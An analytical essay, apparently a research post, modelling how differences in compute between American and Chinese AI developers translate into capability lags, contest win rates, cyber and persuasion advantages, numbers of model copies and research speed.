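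The lag formula already includes copying in *g*, because the threefold gain from methods assumes that both sides get it. Copying is one reason the lag at a ratio of 10 to 1 falls from 17 months to 10, so it can't also explain why measured lags are shorter than 10 months.

### Distillation

Distillation helps the follower far more than the leader, who has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, assuming about 10,000 tokens in each of its 10 million or more exchanges. In September 2026, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International.

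How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. After DeepSeek trained them on R1's outputs, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models matched the scores of models with several times their pretraining compute on graduate-level science, and with hundreds of times or more on school mathematics. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a factor of six in that case.

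An efficiency gain of *e* shortens the lag by ln(*e*)/ln(*g*) years. With *g* at 15, a twofold gain shortens it by three months, a threefold gain by five months, and a fivefold gain by seven. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a threefold gain would be about five months behind instead of ten.

The subtraction fails at lower ratios. With a ratio of 2 and a threefold gain, it puts the follower two months ahead, but the follower can't start distilling the leader's model until it is released. It then has to collect the outputs and train on them. If training alone takes three months, distillation can't reduce the lag much below that, however efficient it is.

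The size of the follower's model sets another limit. On the science test, R1 scored 72%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Guessing would give 25%. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study presented in 2025, found that distillation from an existing teacher beats ordinary training only up to an amount of compute that rises with the size of the student. If a developer also has to train the teacher, and uses it for only one student, ordinary training is usually better. The follower's saving therefore depends on the leader having already trained the teacher.

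Researchers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describing increasingly sophisticated uses of outputs from American models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distilled data give a model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because this would be too expensive and the benefit too small. Epoch AI also thinks a follower still has to do much of its own reinforcement learning.

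### Other reasons for short lags

A difference in compute alone could explain a lag of about six months. A national compute ratio of 9 gives a lag of almost ten months, but Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between leading laboratories gives less than six. If the laboratory ratio is 10, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a threefold gain from distillation produces nearly the same lag. The measured gaps are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

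Release dates also distort the comparison. If the leader holds a finished model longer than the follower does, the measured lag is too short by the difference in holding time. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Customers could first buy a model with a similar score in late April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in America could add a month to the true gap, and suspects that American companies were holding back stronger models when Kimi K3 came out.

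Training for particular tests has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues found that capability looked about 3 points higher on tests that big laboratories publish, which equals two and a half months of progress at the recent pace. If Chinese developers train for tests more than American ones do, their real lag is longer than the index suggests. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may be especially prone to this effect, since they often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

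Models with the same score can also need different amounts of compute to run. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than American models, so it uses more compute to reach the same answer. A follower with such a model can match the leader's scores but run fewer copies.

### What happens when the help stops

Since autumn 2026, American companies and the American government have been cutting off some of these routes, which should help show how much they mattered. If Chinese laboratories are close mainly because the compute ratio between projects is small, blocking distillation will change their lag little. If distillation has been making up for a compute ratio of 10, the lag should grow towards ten months.

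The first reports favour distillation. DeepSeek's researchers expected their lag to grow by three to six months without it. With *g* at 15, that implies a two- to fourfold efficiency gain, in line with Epoch AI's "several". According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. These accounts come from unnamed people, and a model can be late for many reasons.

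The effects of losing compute will be hard to separate from those of losing distillation. On 19 November, a US rule began to require licences for Chinese companies that use clusters of more than roughly 750 H100s, or other advanced American chips above a similar threshold, abroad. Z.ai's model may now slip into 2027. Moonshot has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute.

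Longer intervals between releases increase the average lag, even if each new model is no further behind at release. A model that is 5 months behind at release is 11 months behind when its successor arrives six months later, or 17 months behind if the successor takes a year. The average lag over the interval is 8 months with the six-month wait and 11 months with the one-year wait.

The source of the follower's progress matters even more if the leader slows down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, consider a slowdown by American companies without a deal with China. They divide Chinese capabilities into those China produces with its own chips, talent and data, and those that come from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research.

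During an American pause, Chinese developers would have no new American methods to copy and no stronger models to distil. Suppose the compute ratio is 10 and China's effective compute grows 15-fold a year with American help but only sixfold without it. Catching up would take 10 months with that help and 15 months without it. A six-month pause would use up well over half of a 10-month lead but only about two-fifths of a 15-month lead. The lags measured so far all come from a period when Chinese developers had American help.

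## Contests and thresholds, where a small edge can decide

A leader with ten times the follower's compute has a model that scores about nine points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a lead of perhaps ten months. When both sides are trying to win the same contract or election, or to control the same network, the leader's chance of success also depends on how much a gap in ability affects the result. The same logarithmic returns to compute can therefore lead to a nearly even contest or a very one-sided one.

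### From compute to a chance of winning

The Elo system converts a gap in rating points into odds. A player who is 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, and one who is 800 points ahead has odds of 100 to 1. In general, the odds are 10^(gap/400) to 1.

Suppose that a model's rating rises by the same number of points with each doubling of compute, as under Altman's rule. The rating gap is then proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio *R*. Converting the gap into odds undoes the logarithm, and the odds that the leader wins are *R*^*k*. As a probability, this is

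*P* = *R*^*k* / (*R*^*k* + 1).

The exponent *k* measures how strongly compute affects the result. It equals the number of Elo points gained from a tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. If *k* is 0, both sides are equally likely to win, whatever their compute. If *k* is 1, the odds equal the compute ratio, so a leader with twice the compute wins two games for every one it loses.

The 809 language models that Mertens and colleagues studied suggest a lower *k*, about 0.34. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds of a right answer on MMLU-Pro, and dividing that by ln 10 gives *k*. The test can be made into a contest in which both models try the same questions, one at a time, until only one of them gets a question right and wins. As long as their errors are independent, the leader's odds of winning are its odds of a right answer divided by the follower's, which is *R*^0.34.

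| Compute ratio | Leader wins, *k* = 0.34 | Leader wins, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 56% | 67% |
| 3.5 to 1 | 61% | 78% |
| 10 to 1 | 69% | 91% |

When *k* is 1, the leader's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' total compute. When *k* is 0.34, a leader with ten times the other side's compute still loses almost a third of the time.

### The same formula in economics

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock used this formula to study *rent-seeking*, in which people spend resources to win a prize, such as a legal monopoly, instead of producing something. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, also applies it to battles, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits. Each side's effort takes the place of compute, and the result can be either each side's probability of winning the whole prize or its share of the prize.

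Tullock's version also covers more than two contestants. Each one's chance of winning is its own *C*^*k* divided by the sum of everyone's *C*^*k*. For a country with 60% of the world's compute, the chance of beating everyone else is:

| Rivals | *k* = 0.34 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with 40% | 53% | 60% | 62% |
| Eight with 5% each | 23% | 60% | 74% |

Divided rivals help the leader only if *k* is above 1. When *k* is low, each small rival still has a reasonable chance, and the leader has to beat all eight. A country with 12 times the compute of each rival would then lose to one of them more than three times out of four. So a country with most of the world's compute wins most of these contests only if compute affects the result strongly enough.

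Hirshleifer finds one implication of Tullock's formula unreasonable. A side that spends nothing loses everything, however little its opponent spends. In the alternative that he proposes, the result depends on the difference between the two efforts:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*h*(*C*₂ − *C*₁))).

Here *C*₁ is the leader's effort, *C*₂ is the follower's, and *h* sets how much each unit of difference counts. Elo ratings follow this pattern, since only the difference between two ratings matters. Ratings rise with the logarithm of compute, so the difference between them depends on the ratio of the two sides' compute.

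If a contest depended directly on the difference in compute, the stronger side would win more often as both sides grew, even if the ratio between them stayed the same. With *h* at 0.04, a side with 10 units beats a side with 5 units 55% of the time, while a side with 100 units beats a side with 50 units 88% of the time. Hirshleifer's judgement, which is not based on measurement, is that the difference form should apply where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor, and the victor gets tired or distracted, as in a good deal of politics.

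In this form the weaker side may also do best by giving up. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the two sides are equally effective, but one values the prize four times as much as the other. The side that values it more spends about 66 units and gets 93% of the prize, while its opponent spends nothing. An actor can therefore impose an outcome without a fight, though in this example the difference in how much each side values the prize decides the outcome.

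### Two hundred players of Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) is the clearest source for a measured value of *k* in a real contest. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The models were trained with AlphaZero, which improves a network by having it play against itself. They ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

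Jones saved 2,800 versions of the models at different stages of training. On each board size, every version played every other version 1,024 times, half the games with each colour, and Jones calculated Elo ratings from the results. Jones set the top of the scale using a separate program that plays perfectly on these boards.

On every board, the best rating for a given amount of compute stayed flat while the models played at random, rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattened again at perfect play. On the straight part, ten times the compute added about 500 rating points. Jones summarises this by saying that a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two-thirds of the time.

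Jones's rule rounds *k* down to 1 from 1.25, the value given by 500 points per tenfold increase in compute on the usual scale. With a *k* of 1.25, the leader wins 70% of the time at 2 to 1, 83% at 3.5 to 1 and 95% at 10 to 1. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of straight line in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. But the slope varies between games, and the slopes Zheng and colleagues found in two computer games give a *k* of about 0.6.

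Jones compares the Hex result with a simpler game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. Every number is equally likely to be the highest, so a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time, and *k* is exactly 1. Perhaps each Hex player in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the better strategy wins. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games. Still, the random-number game is a plausible model of any contest that depends on the single best idea, such as a search for a flaw in a rival's defences.

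The flat parts of the curve, where extra compute doesn't improve play, matter as much as the slope. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplies the compute needed to beat random play by four, and the compute needed for perfect play by seven. A leader with ten times the follower's compute can therefore play perfectly on a board only about one size larger. On a smaller board that both can play perfectly, the extra compute gives the leader no advantage. But the range of compute between random and perfect play widens as the board grows, so the leader can keep its advantage for longer in harder games as both sides add compute.

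### Where board games mislead

Hex isolates the effect of compute because both players use the same method, take the same number of turns and see the whole board. A government in a dispute has many inputs besides its AI models, including money, soldiers, allies and laws. If those other inputs are equal on both sides and AI accounts for a quarter of what decides the result, a *k* of 1 becomes 0.25. A leader with ten times the compute then wins 64% of the time instead of 91%.

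The models also practised the exact contest Jones tested them on, millions of times and at almost no cost. Nobody can rehearse a blockade or a constitutional crisis that way. A simulation helps only as far as it resembles the real event, and more compute doesn't make up for wrong assumptions about an opponent.

Jones points out that Elo ratings are limited because they assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the ratings predict nothing. Political contests are often somewhat like this, since a state that is strong at sea may be weak in a trade dispute. Unlike a weaker Hex player, a weaker state can also refuse the contest, find allies or move the dispute to a field where compute matters little.

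For these reasons, 1.25 is probably near the top of the range for political contests, and many will have a *k* well below the 0.34 from the test questions. Some contests have a higher *k* because their rules magnify small differences.

### When only rank counts

In the limit of very large *k*, any lead guarantees victory. Hirshleifer gives two examples: an auction in which the highest bidder takes the whole prize, and a classic set of combat equations in which the larger force always wins. Fogelson and colleagues call such rewards *positional* and give the example of a government contract that goes to the highest-scoring model on some measure.

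When the better model wins the whole contract, convergence on measures with a ceiling doesn't help the follower. Two models may both approach 100% on a test, with the gap between them shrinking every year, and the leader still wins every time. But a follower very close behind needs only a little more compute to overtake the leader and win the contract.

But compute only partly decides which model is better. Given the scatter between individual models that Mertens and colleagues measured, a developer's chance of having the better model corresponds to a *k* of about 0.8. A prize for the better model is therefore more than twice as sensitive to compute as the contest over single test questions, but the developer with more compute is still far from certain to win it, because model development involves luck.

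A series of contests can also magnify a small edge. A leader with twice the compute and a *k* of 0.34 wins 56% of single rounds, but if a majority of 101 independent rounds decides the outcome, it wins about 88% of the time. With 3.5 times the compute, it wins more than 98% of the time. A long war of attrition or a campaign fought in many districts may work somewhat like this, though the rounds are rarely independent.

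The opposite happens if the weaker side needs only one success. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute wins 31% of single rounds, so it has an 85% chance of winning at least one of five. Anyone defending a computer network is in the leader's position here, because a single intrusion can do the damage. The number of rounds each side must win can matter more than the compute ratio.

### Time alone above a threshold

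Win rates apply only when both sides can compete. Some abilities appear suddenly, and the leader may be the only one with such an ability until the follower reaches the same threshold. By the lag formula, that takes between three and ten months for the three compute ratios.

For abilities that are dangerous as soon as someone has them, the main advantage a compute lead can give is a monopoly, which ends when the follower gains the same ability. Fogelson and colleagues add that other quantities, such as the number of targets or the speed of an attack, have no obvious limit, and the leader may stay ahead on these after its monopoly has ended.

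Cyberattacks are the best-documented case. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

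Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Its hardest relevant test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

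The average rose by six steps, while the number of complete attacks went from none to three. An attacker who needs the whole network would care about the number of complete attacks. But the simulation was easier than many real targets because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public, and instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It gave more organisations access over the following months. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), the White House urged the company not to broaden access. The American government could thus influence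 who used the model without owning it or the chips.

### How long the monopoly lasted

Anthropic had expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, but OpenAI did so in about three weeks. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, though ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 30% one. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of shorter security tasks.

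This speed is less surprising given that the two companies had similar amounts of compute. Anthropic crossed the line first, although OpenAI had about 1.5 times as many chips. Two developers of similar size will often reach a new ability at nearly the same time, and which one is first may depend on luck or emphasis.

Mythos Preview was also further ahead of the general trend than of its closest rival. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, places it about seven months ahead of the trend on an index of security skills. A leader can therefore be far ahead of what people expected and still have no period in which it is the only one with a given capability.

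Developers with less compute took longer to reach the same level. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier on short tasks and almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. One would expect this pattern if small differences add up over many steps, although AISI regards the figure for long attacks as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

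GLM-5.2 had matched models from before the April jump, so it was unclear whether the next Chinese models would match Mythos Preview. Kimi K3, announced that month, did not. A model can score well overall and still lack the one ability that matters. Kimi K3 was only 4.4 months behind on Epoch AI's general index, but in a joint British and American evaluation it trailed the leading American models "by a wide margin" at offensive security tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

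Moonshot released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, closing much of this gap in three months. It solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33% for Kimi K3 (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A version trained without any attempt to limit these skills solved 90.5%.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new and better-protected simulations. Neither model completed the hardest one. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, a Chinese developer reached Mythos Preview's April level in about six and a half months.

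| Follower | Time after the announcement of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.5 | 3 weeks |
| Moonshot, with Kimi K3.1 Pro | 6.5 months at most |

The second figure is close to the six months that the lag formula gives for a compute ratio of 3.5. It also falls within Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 18 months, so the forecast was reasonable for China, though wrong for Anthropic's American rival. For about half a year, only American companies had the ability, but no single company had it alone for that long.

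Whether six months is enough depends on how the model is used. In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. An intruder may keep its access after others have acquired the same ability, so a short monopoly can have lasting effects. The paper doesn't estimate how much an attacker could achieve in six months, but the mechanism is plausible and requires only that the first holder act quickly and in secret.

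### Defenders improve too

Finding flaws also helps the people who repair them. By June 2026, the first partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025.

In an attack, *R* in the contest formula is the compute ratio between the model the attacker uses and the model the defender uses. If the two models are equally strong, *R* is 1 and the compute advantage disappears. A hospital or a small country with no compute of its own can defend itself with the leader's model, as long as the leader will sell it. A national lead in compute then protects everyone who has access to the leader's products, and who gets access becomes a political question.

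AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can download a similar ability without safeguards. By AISI's measure, the gap shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index and puts GLM-5.3's lag at the upper end of the newer range.

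Repairs are slow compared with these gaps. Anthropic expects that defending the world's software might take years, while the models advance substantially within months. Even thorough repairs may not be enough, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If defenders fix 90% of 10,000 flaws before the follower reaches the threshold, 1,000 will remain for it to find.

In late October 2026, a run of critical flaws in widely used software led people to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) guesses that behind-the-scenes work to repair the internet has accelerated, and takes reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system is working. However, teams would also be overstretched if the system were falling behind. Lambert expects the rise in discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

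Fogelson and colleagues warn that attack and defence skills may not improve together. One model may be slightly better at finding flaws and another at repairing them or noticing intruders. The result depends on how these skills interact, so a general lead in compute doesn't determine which side benefits. For now, a half-year lead seems to favour defence if the leader shares the model with defenders, and attack if it keeps the model secret.

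### Persuading voters

An election is a winner-takes-all contest, so a slightly more persuasive model could in principle decide a close one. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published two large experiments in 2025 on how a model's persuasiveness grows with its size.

In one study, 24 language models wrote 720 messages on ten American political issues, and researchers tested the messages on about 26,000 people in a survey experiment. The best models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether a message was coherent and on topic. Large models already write coherent, on-topic messages nearly every time, so even larger ones have little left to gain.

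The second experiment used conversations instead of single messages. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Ten times the training compute went with a further shift in opinion of about 1.6 percentage points. On that estimate, the three ratios give the leader these advantages:

| Compute ratio | Extra shift in opinion among people who talk to the model |
|---|---|
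| 2 to 1 | 0.5 points |
| 3.5 to 1 | 0.9 points |
| 10 to 1 | 1.6 points |

Half a point has decided elections. But these are shifts in opinion on an issue, measured right after a conversation, and changing a vote is harder. A campaign would also have to get voters to talk to its model. If one voter in ten did, even the 10-to-1 advantage would shrink to 0.16 points across the electorate.

Methods mattered more than scale. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. A party with an older model and good methods could therefore be more persuasive than one with the newest model and poor methods. (The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.)

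Most parties buy access to AI instead of training it, so two rival campaigns can usually get the same model. If a developer served only one of them, the other could use a model from six months earlier and lose little. A party that controlled which AI system most people used every day would have a much larger advantage, but this advantage would come from controlling the audience. A compute lead might help to win such an audience, but it makes each conversation only slightly more persuasive.

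### Watching and censoring citizens

In its May paper, Anthropic says that the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech, and that security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and communications surveillance on a scale that people alone could not have achieved. Anthropic presents this as a reason to keep China behind in AI. But China's best language models trailed America's throughout this period, which shows that a state can automate much of its repression without leading in AI.

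Many of these tasks have a ceiling. Once a program recognises nearly every face or banned phrase, a better one adds little. Suppose a censor screens a billion messages a day and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, or about 10 million. If errors fall in proportion to reducible loss, a model with twice the compute would cut these false alarms to 9 million a day, and one with ten times the compute would cut them to 7 million.

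A censor that only deletes flagged messages may not care about the difference. One that sends police to every address would care a great deal, but both 7 million and 10 million visits a day are impossible. Making the system precise enough for police visits would take far larger improvements than any of the three compute ratios provides, or a second check on the flagged messages.

A government that wants to use a model to censor its whole population probably cares more about price than about having the most capable model. On security tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Censorship is a different kind of task, but a 45-fold saving at equal reliability suggests that a state may lose little by using a model that is some months behind.

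Authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to carry out repression, and those people can refuse orders. Anthropic's strongest argument for the importance of better models is that powerful AI may remove that dependence. Today's models are capable enough to read messages, but they may not be capable enough to replace a police force, so there could be a real threshold ahead.

A lead between states would affect when each government crosses that threshold. If China is half a year behind, its citizens have half a year longer before their government crosses it. But citizens are not building a rival model, so they would not end their government's monopoly by catching up, as a rival state or company would. Citizens with access to good foreign models could use them to disguise forbidden messages or find weaknesses in the surveillance, which would make surveillance partly a contest again. A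 government can make that much harder by blocking the foreign models, which doesn't require a frontier model.

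## Using compute for more copies, longer thinking and faster research

Only a small part of a developer's compute goes into the final training run of its best model. The rest goes to running finished models, letting them work longer on each problem, and researching better ones. These uses have different returns from training. For example, the number of copies a country can run rises in proportion to its compute, not to the logarithm of its compute, so the leader keeps its full proportional advantage.

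### More copies

If one working copy of a model needs compute *c*, and a country sets aside compute *C* for running models, it can run

*N* = *C* / *c*

copies at once. A leader with 2, 3.5 or 10 times the follower's compute can therefore run 2, 3.5 or 10 times as many copies, as long as both sides' models are equally efficient and both set aside the same share of their chips.

Heim, who led RAND's work on compute, argued in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) that total computing capacity matters more than having the best model. Heim compares AI systems to remote colleagues one never meets in person. How many of these workers an economy has depends on its compute, so a country with ten times China's capacity could employ ten times as many in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year. They stayed about seven months behind,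 but the argument about the number of AI workers doesn't depend on that forecast.

Parrack applies the same reasoning to a 9 to 1 ratio of American to Chinese compute. Even with equally good models, America could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still have more workers than China everywhere else. Parrack treats 9 to 1 as roughly the minimum ratio. If China spent half its compute on research and America spent only the same amount, America would have 8.5 units left for other work and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. But American labs would have to cut their research drastically to reach that ratio. If both countries put half their compute into research, the ratio stays at 9 to 1.

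A leader usually wants its copies to be better as well as more numerous, and these aims compete. Under Hoffmann's rule, ten times the training compute produces a model about 3.2 times as large, which costs about 3.2 times as much to run. If each side runs its own best model, a 10-to-1 lead in compute gives the leader only 3.2 times as many copies. A 3.5-to-1 lead gives it 1.9 times as many, and a 2-to-1 lead 1.4 times. The leader can keep the full ratio by running a smaller model that is about as good as the follower's. (Developers often make their models smaller than Hoffmann's rule suggests so that they are cheaper to run, which reduces the penalty.)

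The value of extra copies depends on how well the work divides. Reading a million contracts divides almost perfectly. But if a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast as one worker. When a share *p* of the work divides among *n* workers, they are faster than a single worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

If 90% of the work can be done in parallel (*p* = 90%), a hundred copies are 9.2 times as fast as one, and a thousand are 9.9 times as fast. A leader with a thousand copies therefore finishes the project in only 7% less time than a rival with a hundred.

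Having more copies helps much more in a search. Suppose two sides' copies all look independently for the same flaw in a piece of software, and each copy is equally likely to find it first. As in Jones's game of random draws, the leader's odds of finding it first equal the ratio of its copies to its rival's, so a leader with ten times as many copies wins 91% of the time, even if the two sides' models are identical.

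Demand for copies can also run out. In mass surveillance, for example, a government that can already read every message would have nothing more to read if it had ten times as many chips. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so a model with 30 billion weights needs 6 × 10^21 operations to read a billion messages of 100 tokens each. About 230 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second and working at 30% of that speed, could do this every day. Writing 10,000 tokens of analysis about each of 1.4 billion people every day would take about 32,000 chips, or several times more, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than reading it. Both numbers are small fractions of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China has.

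Companies and agencies also need time to put AI workers to use. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report on competition between economies, Sytsma (2026) estimates how fast AI might spread by looking at smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption. If AI agents spread at that speed, many of the leader's extra copies will do work of little value at first. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster than democracies do. For example, if the follower puts three times as large a share of its compute to good use, a leader with nine times as much compute has only three times as many useful workers.

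### Longer thinking

A developer can also use more compute on each problem, by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning or make several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 10% with two attempts, 40% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The gain is almost proportional to compute at first, then levels off because the chance of success can't exceed 100%.

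Real attempts are not independent, so the gains level off sooner. GPT-5, for example, always solved about a third of METR's longer tasks and never solved another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, its overall success rate is 50% with one attempt, 58% with two and 67% with ten, after which more attempts add almost nothing.

Bradley Brown and colleagues measured the effect over a wider range in 2024. They had a language model attempt a set of real software repairs up to 250 times. It solved 16% of them with a single attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The returns were roughly logarithmic, averaging five percentage points for each doubling of compute. At that rate, a leader gains 5 points over a follower by using twice as much compute per task, 9 points by using 3.5 times as much, and 17 points by using ten times as much.

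Making many attempts also requires a way to recognise the one that worked. Software tests can do this automatically for many bug fixes. Brown and colleagues found that on problems without such a check, more attempts stopped helping after several hundred, whether the final answer was the most common one or was chosen by another model. Extra thinking is therefore most useful where success is easy to verify, as in mathematics with computer-checked proofs, programming and some cyberattacks. It probably helps less with diplomatic strategy, which nobody can test in advance.

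A follower can use longer thinking to make up for a weaker model. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, a player trained with a tenth of its opponent's compute could match that opponent by using about 15 times as much compute on each move. If the same relationship holds at other ratios, a follower would need 2.3 times the compute per move to offset a 2-to-1 gap in training compute, and 4.4 times to offset a 3.5-to-1 gap.

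Using more compute on each task helps the follower on a few important tasks, but makes its shortage of copies worse. A country with a tenth of the leader's total compute that uses 15 times as much on each task can complete only 1/150 as many tasks. It might match the leader in planning a single cyberattack but still be unable to offer AI workers of the same quality to its whole economy. Hex is far simpler than language, so the extra compute needed to compensate for a weaker language model could be much higher or lower.

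### Faster research

More compute also helps labs find better methods faster, because they can run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one could do research roughly 1.9 times as fast, if their models were equally capable. The gain is less than proportional because research can't be fully done in parallel, since many experiments make sense only after earlier ones have given their results.

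If research speed is a power of compute, Parrack's figures imply an exponent of

ln(1.9) / ln(3.5) ≈ 0.51,

so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. This exponent comes from a single estimate, and company budgets suggest that it could be higher. AI Futures Project points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. Since about half of OpenAI's compute goes to serving customers, the ratio for research is nearer 3 to 1. Suppose that research speed is a power of compute multiplied by a power of labour, with exponents that add up to 1. A company that spends its money well then divides its budget in proportion to the exponents, which gives compute an exponent of 0.75.

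| Compute ratio | Research speed, exponent 0.51 | Research speed, exponent 0.75 | Lead gained per year, exponent 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | 1.9 times | 2.6 times | 4 months |
| 10 to 1 | 3.3 times | 5.6 times | 11 months |

The last column gives the extra time the follower would need, at its own pace, to catch up. These figures assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader, and that each year its methods improve threefold and its effective compute grows 15-fold. In reality, methods leak. If every new method reaches the follower after six months, the leader's advantage in methods is limited to what it discovered in the last six months.

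A large compute lead lets the leader slow down without falling behind. A leader with 3.5 times the follower's compute can match the follower's research speed using 29% of its own compute, or work 1.4 times as fast using 57%. Parrack suggests that American labs could use the rest for safety and for protecting their models from theft.

### Why compute limits research

Researchers have to test their ideas, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If all the chips are busy, additional researchers mostly wait. AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI increases a lab's pool of research talent a thousandfold, each new researcher is as productive as the best human, and compute stays the same. In that case, research goes only 25 times as fast.

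As a power law, this gives talent an exponent of ln(25)/ln(1,000), or 0.47. Twice the talent then makes research 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent makes it 1.9 times as fast, which is as much as Parrack expects from a 3.5-fold lead in compute. So AI Futures Project seems to go too far in concluding that even two to four times America's talent would make little difference for China. A better reason to discount China's human talent is that AI models are taking over more of the research, and the number of models doing research depends on compute.

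The size of new models creates another bottleneck. The number of nearly full-scale experiments a lab can run is its research compute divided by the compute each one takes. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute and also puts ten times as much into each large model, it can run no more of these experiments than the follower, though it learns what works at a larger scale.

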